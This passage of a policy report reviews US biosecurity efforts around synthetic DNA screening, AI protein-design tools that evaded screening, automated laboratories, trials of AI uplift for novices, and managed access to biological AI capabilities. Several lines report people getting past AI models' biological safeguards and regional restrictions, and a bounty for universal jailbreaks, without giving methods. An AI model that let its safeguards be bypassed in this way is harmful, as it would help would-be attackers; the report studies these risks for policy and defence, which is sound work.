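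The supplier also confirms who is ordering and, for a sequence of concern, whether that person has a legitimate use for it. The buyer may not be the end user, so federal guidance from 2023 recommended that suppliers verify end users too. It also recommended that everyone involved record any later transfers, according to the *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* page from ASPR, the preparedness office in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

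When an order is flagged, staff talk to the customer. They may ask what the project is and contact the customer's institution. The explanation is often innocent, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need pieces of dangerous organisms. If the answers do not satisfy the staff, they can refuse the order and report it to the authorities.

Suppliers keep records whether or not they fill the order. A companion guide from HHS recommended keeping them for at least three years, or as long as eight if doing so was not too burdensome. Investigators can use the records to trace material after an incident.

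### Why AI-designed sequences are harder to recognise

The sequence check judges danger by similarity to known threats. This works well for natural pathogens and close copies of them. But a protein's effects depend on its shape and chemistry, and two proteins with very different sequences can have the same function. Design tools can search for such alternatives, usually for good reasons, such as making an enzyme more stable. If someone used one to redesign a toxin, the new sequence might not resemble any on the screening list.

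Screeners could flag weaker resemblances, but they would then stop many more harmless orders, and staff would have to investigate each one. They need a way to predict what a sequence does, which is a much harder scientific problem than finding its nearest relative. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded that list-based screening would probably fail to detect future AI designs.

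The National Academies judged in a report that the AI tools then available could design simple molecules such as toxins, some of which might pass screening. The tools were much less able to design a virus that could cause a pandemic, because they could not accurately predict how a virus spreads or causes disease.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether screening programs used by DNA suppliers could detect versions of proteins of concern that had been altered with AI design software. The programs could not do so reliably. The group, which included people from Microsoft and from DNA suppliers, developed fixes that suppliers began using. Detection improved greatly for the designs most likely to keep their original function, though the programs still missed some.

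The experiment showed that AI tools could expose a weakness in screening based on known threats, and that cooperation could fix much of it fairly quickly. The experiment took place on computers, so it does not show how many of the designs would have worked as real proteins. A fix for one generation of design tools may not work for the next, so testing has to continue.

### Rath's six recommendations

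In a memo for the Federation of American Scientists two years earlier, Rath had asked for this kind of cooperation between people who build design tools and people who screen DNA. She warned that someone could design a dangerous agent with an AI tool and then have it made, because not every supplier screened its orders. She addressed six recommendations to the Department of Energy and NIST.

- **Bring the two groups together.** The agencies would convene tool developers, screeners and experts in security, ethics and law. Developers would explain what their models could do and what that meant for screening. The group would also discuss shared safeguards, such as keeping logs of users' requests and training models to refuse harmful ones.
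- **Measure how good the tools are.** An advisory group would look for performance measures that helped screeners judge the risk from protein-design tools.
- **Pay for AI-based screening.** National laboratories would support new screening methods, because companies had little commercial reason to develop them. Rath's model was Fun GCAT, a programme run by the intelligence agencies' research arm to work out whether a DNA sequence poses a threat.
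- **Test screening systematically.** Security specialists and screening developers would attack existing systems in structured exercises, known as red teaming, to see whether they caught AI-assisted variants of dangerous sequences.
- **Certify where designs come from.** A design tool could attach a cryptographically signed certificate to its output, listing the inputs the user had given it. A DNA supplier could then look for signs of harmful intent.
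- **Have third parties evaluate the tools.** Independent evaluators would examine how each design tool might affect screening and pass the results to suppliers. Rath compared this to the crash tests that car insurers run to help set premiums.

The strongest of these proposals are the testing and the AI-based screening. Both directly address the weakness that Wittmann and colleagues later demonstrated, and neither needs every tool developer to cooperate. Rath was also right that the market would not provide them on its own, because a supplier that screens better than its competitors gains few customers and may annoy some with delays.

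The performance measures need more work. Rath gave the example of sequence recovery, a common benchmark in which a tool receives the backbone of a natural protein, proposes a sequence for it, and is scored on how closely its proposal matches the real sequence. This measures how well a tool reproduces natural proteins, but screeners worry most about designs that work without resembling them. The memo left the advisory group to find a better measure.

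A more serious problem is that certificates would help only if most honest customers had them, because otherwise a missing certificate would mean nothing. Many researchers still order natural sequences or edit them by hand, and many design tools are open source, so nobody could make every copy issue certificates. Companies might also object to showing suppliers the inputs behind a valuable drug candidate. Certificates could still be useful within a closed system, for example if a company offered a design service and a DNA supplier agreed to process its customers' orders faster.

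Rath did not estimate the cost of any of the six proposals. An official at NIST could have started on the first with almost no money, but the research and testing would have needed a budget.

### Thirteen years of voluntary guidance

The government had been slow to act on screening DNA orders even before AI complicated the task. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus chemically, which showed that synthesis could be misused, and by the mid-2000s private groups had developed screening software for suppliers. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by government and industry.

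HHS published a draft of its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* in November 2009 and a final version in 2010. The guidance applied only to suppliers of synthetic double-stranded DNA. It recommended that they check customers and sequences and follow up on problems. It was voluntary, but it reminded suppliers of their existing legal duties under the rules on regulated pathogens and exports, according to the Institute for Progress's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*.

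HHS revised its guidance in October 2023 to cover RNA as well as DNA and to advise customers, resellers and the makers of benchtop DNA synthesisers. HHS (2023) also said that screening should expand, as methods improved, from regulated organisms to every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. This change matters for AI-designed sequences because screening would focus less on where a sequence comes from and more on what it does.

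### The 2024 framework and its suspension

OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, issued on 29 April 2024 under Executive Order 14110, was to require researchers with federal life sciences grants to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that followed the framework. The requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Stricter sequence checks, with a window of 50 nucleotides instead of 200, would follow in October 2026.

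The framework relied heavily on trusting suppliers, who declared their own compliance, for instance on a template form from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They could use any commercial, open-source or in-house screening software, but were supposed to apply NIST's standards where those existed. A customer could check that a supplier had signed a declaration but could not easily tell whether the supplier's screening worked.

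Nine days after the funding condition was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page carried a notice that a new version was coming. Universities that had prepared for the original rules had to wait for new ones, and suppliers had little reason to invest in meeting requirements that might soon change.

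Outside groups sent OSTP advice in the meantime. In June 2025 EBRC, the engineering biology consortium, supported the order's aim of "verifiable" screening and asked for third parties to assess suppliers' systems. Weathers (2025), writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* that screening should also be put into law.

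The deadline passed in early August 2025 without a replacement. On 24 June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia wrote to OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, about the risks from AI and the trade in synthetic DNA. Ossoff (2026) knew of no new framework.

### The open letter of June 2026

Ossoff cited an open letter published three weeks earlier, on 3 June. Its signatories asked legislators to require screening and record-keeping for synthetic DNA and RNA and for the equipment that makes them, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). They warned that AI might substantially lower the knowledge barriers that had kept people from obtaining biological weapons.

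The letter's signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates, national security experts from both parties and leaders of American DNA companies. This list comes from *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organise the letter. It is not clear whether anyone from FAS signed.

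The AI executives could easily support mandatory screening because it would put the work on other companies and might reduce the pressure to restrict AI models. The DNA companies' signatures are better evidence that the idea was practical, because those companies would have to do the screening. But they also stood to gain if the law made their cheaper competitors bear the same costs. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) counted industry support among the main reasons for the issue's political momentum, but also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves.

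The same month, FAS published its own criticism in *Transforming American Biosecurity*, which complained that basic oversight of DNA synthesis had taken two decades, including 13 years to update the first guidance. The paper claimed that a single responsible agency could have introduced screening in 18 months and tested a no-fault system for reporting suspicious orders within two years. The complaint about delay is much easier to support than these figures, which are guesses about an agency that has never existed.

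### The policy of 5 November 2026

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. It keeps the 2024 framework's basic method of controlling what federally funded researchers may buy, but suppliers can no longer simply vouch for themselves.

Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and anyone they pass the money to, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from "Adherent Suppliers". HHS will publish a list of these with help from the Department of Agriculture, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. To get on the list, a supplier must:

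- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening service that NIST has verified;
- verify its customers' identity and legitimacy;
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities;
- keep screening records for at least eight years.

NIST will do most of the technical work. It will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and red-team both screening services and suppliers. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to bodies such as the FBI, and suppliers will report any concerns they cannot resolve. A benchtop machine will have to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. These details come from NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026).

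A researcher who violates the policy can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control purchasing centrally instead of relying on each laboratory to check a list.

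The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, and all of them will be in force in October 2027, some 17 years after the first voluntary guidance. Wang (2026) quoted several biosecurity specialists on the policy in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse, but he found some of the key wording vague and was not convinced that the minimum length for screening was low enough.

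Endy and Esvelt worried about whether the institutions involved could do the work. NIST has a great deal to finish in a short time, and its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". If it verifies screeners late, suppliers cannot qualify on schedule, and researchers will have few suppliers to buy from. Esvelt also expected university biosafety officers to have a heavy workload, since they must set up the new committees for high-risk research during the same period.

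### Rath's proposals beside the policy

The policy covers several of the subjects Rath raised, but mostly as they apply to DNA suppliers. It deals with how well screening systems perform, whereas half of her recommendations were about the performance, outputs or evaluation of design tools.

| Rath's recommendation | The November 2026 policy | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Bring tool developers and screeners together | No apparent requirement to do so | None apparent |
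| Measure the performance of design tools | NIST sets standards for screeners, not for design tools | Weak |
| Pay for AI-based screening | NIST maintains an algorithm for sequences of concern, with no assured money | Partial |
| Test screening systematically | NIST red-teams screeners and suppliers | Strong |
| Certify the origin of designs | No apparent provision | None apparent |
| Have third parties evaluate design tools | NIST verifies screening services instead | Weak |

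Systematic testing is the closest match, but Rath wanted it to include variants made with AI tools, which the policy may not guarantee. NTI recommended that Congress authorise NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences, which suggests that NTI did not consider the matter settled. NIST can build on earlier work. Signature Science's *Inter-Tool Analysis of a NIST Dataset* compared several screening programs on sequences that NIST had assembled, but that dataset was meant to assess baseline performance, not to find the limits of the best systems.

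Testing could also achieve part of what Rath's third recommendation was meant to achieve. If NIST refuses to verify programs that miss AI-designed threats, the programs' developers will have a commercial reason to improve them, which Rath thought they lacked. How well this works will depend on how hard the tests are and how often NIST changes them. The White House plans to review the policy at least every four years, which is a long time in protein design, but NIST may be able to update its standards and algorithm more often.

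Scientists have made some progress on Rath's first recommendation without a federal mandate. The *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* brought together protein designers and biosecurity experts in January 2025, and its recommendations included better screening of AI-designed sequences and regular meetings between scientists and policymakers. The Wittmann study went further because tool users, suppliers and screening developers worked on the same problem.

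None of this shows that Rath's memo influenced the policy. HHS had already suggested in 2023 that suppliers test whether their own systems caught sequences of concern, and EBRC was among the groups that asked for outside assessment in 2025. Rath's more distinctive ideas, certificates and evaluations of design tools for the benefit of DNA suppliers, show the least sign of being adopted.

### Alexanian's plan for automated laboratories

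A DNA supplier does not see how its material is used in a laboratory. In her memo, Alexanian proposed that operators of automated laboratories should know who is using them and for what purpose. She thought existing biosafety practice could cover most of the risks. Her proposed guidance would deal with remote customers and unsupervised experiments.

She borrowed her proposed customer checks from DNA screening. A cloud lab would verify the identity of every remote user and, for work with a higher dual-use risk, check that the customer had a legitimate purpose. Large cloud-lab companies already did some screening and monitoring, but each followed its own practices.

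The proposed checks on experiments were more original. Operators of automated laboratories usually review a customer's protocol before running it, because a failed run wastes time and materials. Alexanian wanted guidance on when that review should also consider misuse, starting from the categories in the federal policy on dual-use research. If a customer sent in a biological agent, the laboratory would sequence its DNA to confirm the label.

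Alexanian proposed two checks for self-driving laboratories. If the AI system ordered a sequence of concern, a person might have to approve it, and after a certain number of experimental cycles, the laboratory would screen whatever the system had made. She did not suggest a number, but a sensible one would probably depend on the organism, because ten rounds of changes to a harmless enzyme matter less than one change to a viral vector.

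Alexanian also asked the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense to fund models that predict dangerous results, so that software could monitor experiments for anomalies as they ran. This was the least certain part of the plan because, as she acknowledged, biological systems are hard to predict. Such a model would miss some dangers and interrupt some harmless work, so it would be more useful as an addition to human approval than as a replacement.

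The government would first gather companies and academics to identify good practice, and OSTP would then lead the agencies in writing voluntary guidance. After laboratories had tried it out, the government could eventually require federally funded researchers to use only automated laboratories that followed it. Alexanian took this sequence directly from the history of DNA screening.

It was reasonable to start with voluntary measures, because few people in 2023 had practical experience of securing a self-driving laboratory, and a premature rule could have fixed the wrong practices in place. But the voluntary route can be slow. DNA screening was voluntary guidance for 13 years before OSTP attached it to funding, and the first attempt to do so stalled within days. Alexanian cited a forecast from a 2021 World Health Organization exercise that automated laboratories would raise dual-use concerns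 within five years. If that forecast was right, a process as slow as the one for DNA would finish far too late.

### What covers automated laboratories now

There appears to be no federal guidance specifically for automated laboratories. In June 2026, FAS still listed cloud labs among the challenges that the government handled haphazardly, and it wanted any new oversight body to have authority over access to these labs.

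Other rules cover some of this work. A self-driving laboratory with federal life sciences funding will have to buy its DNA from an Adherent Supplier, so a flagged order should reach a verified screener whether a person or an AI system placed it. The July 2026 U.S. Government policy on high-risk research also applies to federally funded experiments in automated laboratories. It replaced the dual-use categories that Alexanian had wanted to build on, but operators could use its list of seven dangerous outcomes for the same purpose when they review protocols.

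The main gap is that a private company could run a cloud lab for privately funded remote customers without any general federal duty to ask who they are. Neither policy was designed to specify when an operator should stop an autonomous experiment so that a person can review it. The July policy depends on a scientist stating in advance what the research might produce, which is difficult if an AI system chooses each experiment based on the results of the last one.

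Alexanian may get another chance to pursue the idea from outside government. On the day the White House issued the DNA policy, she joined Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity nonprofit, to run its work on DNA security. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) announced a separate programme, led by Janika Schmitt, that will begin with services such as automated laboratories and contract research companies, and materials such as live pathogens. The programme is at an early stage, and its priorities may change.

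### The burden on small suppliers

Much of the cost of mandatory screening is the same for suppliers of any size. A small supplier still needs software, secure records and someone qualified to investigate flagged orders, but has fewer sales to pay for them. If the cost drove small companies out of the market, researchers would face higher prices and the largest suppliers would become more powerful.

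The government responded to this concern about the 2023 guidance in ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which states that the vast majority of suppliers already did similar screening. That is reassuring about the basic checks but less so about the new policy, which adds outside verification, longer record-keeping and mandatory reports. It also gives little information about the minority that did not screen, which may well include some of the smallest companies.

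Small suppliers need not build everything themselves. The policy lets suppliers, equipment makers and resellers meet some requirements jointly, and it separates the screening service from the company that makes the DNA. Alexanian spent several years developing a free, open-source screening tool, and Hopkins recommended expanding the American industry that screens orders for other companies. Neither removes the cost of having a person follow up flagged orders. Rath's evaluations of design tools could have helped, because she intended them partly for new and small suppliers that could not afford to study every tool.

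According to the policy's preamble, responsible companies have had to compete against those that skip safeguards. The absence of a rule therefore puts responsible companies at a disadvantage. A requirement covering all suppliers would end that disadvantage, but one tied to federal funding only reduces it.

### Foreign suppliers

Researchers can order DNA from other countries, so strict American rules might send business abroad. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected that the policy applies only in the United States. FAS has raised the related worry that cheap Chinese suppliers threaten American intellectual property.

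The policy gives foreign companies a reason to comply, because American grantees may not buy from any supplier, foreign or American, that fails to qualify. Hopkins noted that conditions on access to the American market may spread screening worldwide through economic incentives instead of diplomacy. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand were also working on screening, and common international standards would spare suppliers from having to meet several sets of rules.

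This argument is fairly strong for companies that sell to American universities and weak for those that mostly serve customers elsewhere. The industry's concentration helps somewhat, since a strategy IFP published in June 2026 found that a few companies and countries dominate the supply of complex synthetic genes. It estimated that screening by roughly 80% of commercial suppliers would meaningfully reduce the risk, provided that outsiders could not tell which ones did not screen. The government's public list of compliant suppliers, which researchers need in order to obey the policy, makes that condition harder to meet.

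### Buyers without federal money

The policy's most important limit is that it applies only to federally funded work, a gap that FAS's June paper had identified in biosecurity rules generally. Private laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from any supplier that will sell to them. The policy says its implementation should encourage screening of all orders, but NTI found no means of enforcing this.

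Esvelt hoped that suppliers would apply the same checks to every customer. Many probably will, because running two systems is inconvenient and they would not want to explain why they had screened a university but not an anonymous buyer. But a supplier with no federally funded customers can ignore the policy.

The rules for benchtop synthesisers also leave a gap for machines already in laboratories. Gronvall pointed out that the rules apply to new equipment, and that the government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require them to. Monrad and colleagues considered securing these existing machines essential to their strategy, but knew of nobody working on it full-time.

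Gronvall also argued more broadly that screening is necessary but is one measure among many, and that scientists can alter organisms without ordering synthetic genes. She wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic of any origin. Monrad and colleagues partly agree. They reported that recent technical advances had made screening gene-length orders insufficient by itself, and said they would give screening a lower priority if it became much less reliable. For now, they consider it worth completing, both as a safeguard and as practice in designing checks that legitimate researchers can accept.

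Only Congress can extend the screening requirement to privately funded buyers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the Cotton–Klobuchar bill would cover every supplier that sells to customers in the United States. A law would also be harder for a later administration to cancel.

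## The 2025 expert roundtable on AI and biological risk

The 2023 memos proposed ways to control biological AI without settling how much AI adds to the danger. FAS took up that question on 12 June 2025, when it and its funder, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), brought more than 50 people from universities, companies and government to the Lyle Hotel in Washington for a roundtable. Participants included staff from the offices of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan and officials from the NSCEB. Seven months later, FAS published *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which contains three findings, five policy options and the three background papers that participants had received before the event.

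A meeting like this can show which worries people from different fields share and which solutions they might accept. It also introduces congressional staff to experts they can call later. But it cannot measure how much AI helps someone make a pathogen. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) report mostly attributes views to "participants" or "several attendees" without counting them, so readers cannot tell whether most participants held a view or only a few did. FAS drew up the options from the discussion and its own later analysis, and notes that participants did not necessarily endorse them.

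### What the participants concluded

Participants broadly shared two familiar concerns, that language models could help more people attempt dangerous work and that design tools could let experts do more than they can now. They thought a single set of rules, like those governments have used for other weapons of mass destruction, would suit these two problems poorly. They also noted that people can connect AI tools, so a safeguard on one model may not cover what several can do together.

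The Federation of American Scientists report is somewhat inconsistent about how certain this is. It states in the finding's heading that AI "is reshaping" biological risk by lowering barriers, but in its conclusion it calls many of the most serious pathways speculative, which fits the evidence better.

Participants also found that testing lags behind the models. One participant observed that the research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022. Biology makes the delay worse because data are uneven and results vary between settings. Much laboratory skill is also tacit knowledge, learned by doing and hard to write down. Participants wanted tests that resembled real use, in which people switch between models and link them to other tools. They suggested publishing the general results and sharing sensitive details only with selected people.

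Participants were more confident about the remedy. They favoured combining safeguards on AI models, checks by DNA suppliers and similar businesses, and better detection and response in case prevention fails. Several thought the measures outside the models were the most practical. A DNA supplier's check, for example, works whichever model an attacker has used.

These layers can fail too. BioWatch, the federal programme for detecting biological agents in cities, produced false alarms when it picked up naturally occurring microbes, and officials lost trust in it. The case for acting despite uncertainty is strongest for measures such as disease surveillance, which would also help in a natural outbreak. It is weaker for restrictions on AI models, because they hinder legitimate researchers whether or not the threat proves real.

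### Differences among the background papers

Hamza Chaudhry, who leads FLI's work on AI and national security, argued that the obstacles to biological terrorism were shrinking. Most terrorists who tried to use biological weapons had failed because it was too hard to obtain, grow and weaponise a pathogen. But in 2017 researchers made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. A future attacker might also send AI-generated instructions to a cloud lab instead of learning to do the work. Chaudhry accepted that existing models offered little help, and mentioned a proposal to license high-risk biological AI only if dangerous capabilities clearly emerged.

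Oliver Stephenson of FAS examined the available controls and found gaps in all of them. Export controls work on equipment, but anyone can send an AI model across a border in moments. Models that refuse dangerous requests also refuse some harmless ones, and users can often get round the refusals. Stephenson added that few people understood both AI and biology well enough to design better controls. According to the paper, the price of synthetic DNA had fallen from about $10 per base pair in 2000 to less than 10 cents, but the decline had largely levelled off.

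Yong-Bee Lim, also of FAS, gave more weight to people's intentions. Easier access to a technology matters only if someone wants to do harm with it, so Lim wanted analysts to follow military doctrine and social norms as well as technical progress. Lim also warned that hype about new technologies comes with swings between abundant and scarce support, whereas work such as disease surveillance needs steady effort.

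The difference between Chaudhry and Lim affects what officials should monitor. If capability is the main limit, tests of new models could give warning of the danger. If intent matters as much, the same model could be far more dangerous in one political climate than in another, and tests would not detect the change. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), the joint project's final report, combined the two views by defining threat as intent multiplied by capability.

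### The early studies and their critics

Chaudhry and Stephenson relied mainly on two studies from early 2024 for evidence on uplift. In RAND's study, people playing attackers planned biological attacks, some with language models and some with only the internet. Experts found no statistically significant difference in the quality of the plans. OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave at most a "mild uplift" in the accuracy and completeness of people's answers, and that result was not statistically significant either.

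These results are now mainly of historical interest. They suggest that the models of the time added little to what a planner could find online, but a non-significant result does not rule out a small effect. Neither result shows what people could do in a laboratory.

Critics thought the whole debate went beyond the available evidence. The Federation of American Scientists report cites a September 2024 article by Filippa Lentzos and three colleagues, "Apathy and Hyperbole Cloud the Real Risks of AI Bioweapons", on how much practical knowledge it takes to turn a plausible AI answer into a reliable biological result. Stephenson quotes Peppin and colleagues, who wrote in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that existing studies were often speculative or had weak and opaque methods. Their criticism also applies to studies that find a model safe.

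Meanwhile, AI developers were becoming more cautious. Chaudhry noted that OpenAI had rated its o3 model a "medium" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because the model's knowledge and capabilities in these areas kept improving. These decisions show that companies with detailed knowledge of their models took the risk seriously, but not how many more people could make a pathogen with a model's help.

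### A randomised trial in a laboratory

Two weeks after the roundtable, a much better test began in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

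The tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a viral vector, and measure RNA. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them protocols, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly, and virus production.

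| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference among regular attenders was statistically significant. So few people completed the central tasks (four with AI and five without) that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. Given the low rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

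They therefore pooled the data from all five tasks after the trial. Their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most likely explanation, but the data are also compatible with no benefit. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they finished cell culture about six days sooner.

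The AI models gave participants usable instructions for cell culture, but often gave them wrong sequences and reagents during DNA assembly. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model. A video can show what sterile technique or a healthy cell looks like, which is hard to convey in text.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. That is a conflict of interest, because the companies benefit from a finding of low risk. But the funders had no authority over the trial's design, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, and the people who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

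Tests of tasks done on a computer gave a very different result. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts with only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

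### How far the new evidence answers the sceptics

The laboratory trial largely addresses Peppin and colleagues' complaint about poor methods, and its findings on practical skill mostly support the sceptics. AI greatly improved novices' answers on a computer but made much less difference when they had to do the laboratory work, so a high benchmark score by itself is a poor measure of danger.

But the trial also gives some reason to doubt that laboratory skill is a solid barrier. Experts had expected cell culture to be difficult without a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. DNA assembly went badly partly because the models gave wrong information, and newer models may well correct this. Hong and colleagues pointed to later systems for biology that make fewer such errors, and warned against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The models they tested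 are now about a year and a half old. The trial also did not test Chaudhry's scenario, in which an automated laboratory does the manual work.

In other respects, the trial was easier than a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. Nobody had to carry out the whole process or turn the result into a weapon.

By the statistical model's estimate, AI made novices about 1.3 times as likely to complete the central tasks. Since 6.6% of the internet-only group completed them, that would mean roughly two more successes per hundred novices, though the true number could be zero or much higher. How much this matters depends on how many people would try, which is Lim's point about intent.

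Neither study tested whether AI lets experts do more than they could before. The roundtable treated this as half of the problem, and for state programmes it is probably the more important half. The evidence against large uplift for novices therefore gives little reassurance about experts using design tools.

### Four options for government

FAS's first option was a standing federal programme to measure how much AI helps with biological tasks and to repeat the tests as models change. Evaluators would need a stable set of tasks and a comparison group without AI. A full laboratory trial is too slow to run for every new model. The Cambridge trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. A rapid programme would have to rely mostly on computer tests, with occasional laboratory trials to check what the scores mean.

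The January report did not specify who should run the programme. In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists recommended giving CAISI more capacity for rapid, independent evaluations. It wanted evaluators to work from specific threats and concentrate on the steps that the government considers hardest for an attacker. A model that removes a real obstacle could add far more risk than one that makes an easy step slightly easier.

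FAS also suggested that Congress pay for longer research on uplift, including cheaper benchmarks and more real-world studies, but did not estimate the cost. The Cambridge trial strengthens the case for this research, because a larger or longer trial with current models could detect effects that it missed. The trial also provides a good reason to prefer measurement to the opinions of another roundtable. Specialists and skilled forecasters surveyed before the results were known predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the central tasks, and both figures were far too high.

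The option on DNA synthesis was to use good screening practices more widely, analyze customers and orders better, and make it clearer how to report suspicious ones. The White House's November 2026 policy has since required much of this for federally funded purchases. The case for the option does not depend on how the dispute over uplift is resolved, because an attacker who needs synthetic DNA has to obtain it with or without AI.

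FAS's last option was for the executive branch to coordinate or consolidate its responsibilities for AI and biology. Chaudhry gave the example of an AI system that can design DNA. The government could treat it as a munition subject to export controls, as ordinary software or as a public health matter, and a different body might take charge in each case. The January report left the structure open, but FAS later argued for a dedicated biosecurity agency.

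### Managed access

FAS addressed the remaining option, managed access, to AI developers. Under this approach, a developer gives users different levels of access to a model's biological capabilities according to the risk, and logs and monitors what they do. The developer can then answer a request for some users and refuse it for others, rather than applying one rule to everyone.

For example, a student who asked how to keep cells alive would get an answer immediately. A vaccine researcher who wanted to predict which mutations help a virus escape immunity might first have to prove their identity and explain the project. The developer would keep a record and look for unusual patterns, such as a series of harmless-looking questions that together describe a dangerous experiment.

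The Federation of American Scientists developed the idea further in its May report. Developers would make low-risk defensive capabilities widely available, control access to medium-risk ones and withhold the most dangerous from everyone except trusted defenders. They could also release a powerful model in stages, giving defenders and government evaluators access before the public. OpenAI had already restricted GPT-Rosalind similarly.

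The hardest part is deciding whom to trust. A developer can easily approve a researcher at a famous university, but a capable scientist at a small company or in a poor country may have trouble proving that they are trustworthy. FAS recognised that the system could favour insiders and delay useful research. It recommended clear criteria for each level of access, regular reviews of whether restrictions were still needed, and a way to widen access as risks fell. These safeguards are sensible, but companies could ignore them unless a law or contract required them.

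Existing safeguards are also fairly easy to get past. In the study by Zhang, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work. The scientists who evaded Anthropic's biological safeguards had also evaded its regional restrictions, according to the Congressional Research Service. OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a universal way past ChatGPT's biological safeguards. Such rewards help a company find weaknesses before attackers do, but they cannot prove that none remain. Identity checks and logs could help when refusals fail, because there would at least be a record of the user who got past them.

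Managed access offers little protection once an equally capable model is free to download. FAS accepted that permanent restrictions would often be impossible and that the realistic aim was to give defenders time. The policy's value then depends on whether they use that time, for example to improve DNA screening or prepare vaccines.

Participants in the Cambridge trial had models without the usual safety classifiers and still gained only modestly, so strict controls on novices would probably have prevented little harm in mid-2025. The better reasons for managed access are the possibility that newer models give novices much more help and the unmeasured risk from experts. Developers could reasonably reserve the strictest checks for advanced capabilities and leave ordinary biology questions open.

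### Biology in the rest of the series

The biology roundtable was one of six in the joint project, which also gave six briefings to policymakers. In its final report, the Federation of American Scientists still considered laboratory work, tacit knowledge and access to materials significant barriers. Its worst case for biology was an attack that developed faster than the authorities could detect and respond to it. It might also be hard for warning systems to distinguish an engineered outbreak from a natural one. These risks are a reason to invest in public health even if AI's contribution to the threat remains uncertain.

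FAS scheduled the gala and a four-hour afternoon forum on Capitol Hill for 20 May, in place of the planned global summit. FAS's notice, *AI & Global Risk Capitol Hill Forum* (2026), listed speakers including Harshini Mukundan, who leads chemical and biological programmes at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and two members of the House of Representatives. FAS planned to hold the forum under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

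## Advice to the White House and federal agencies

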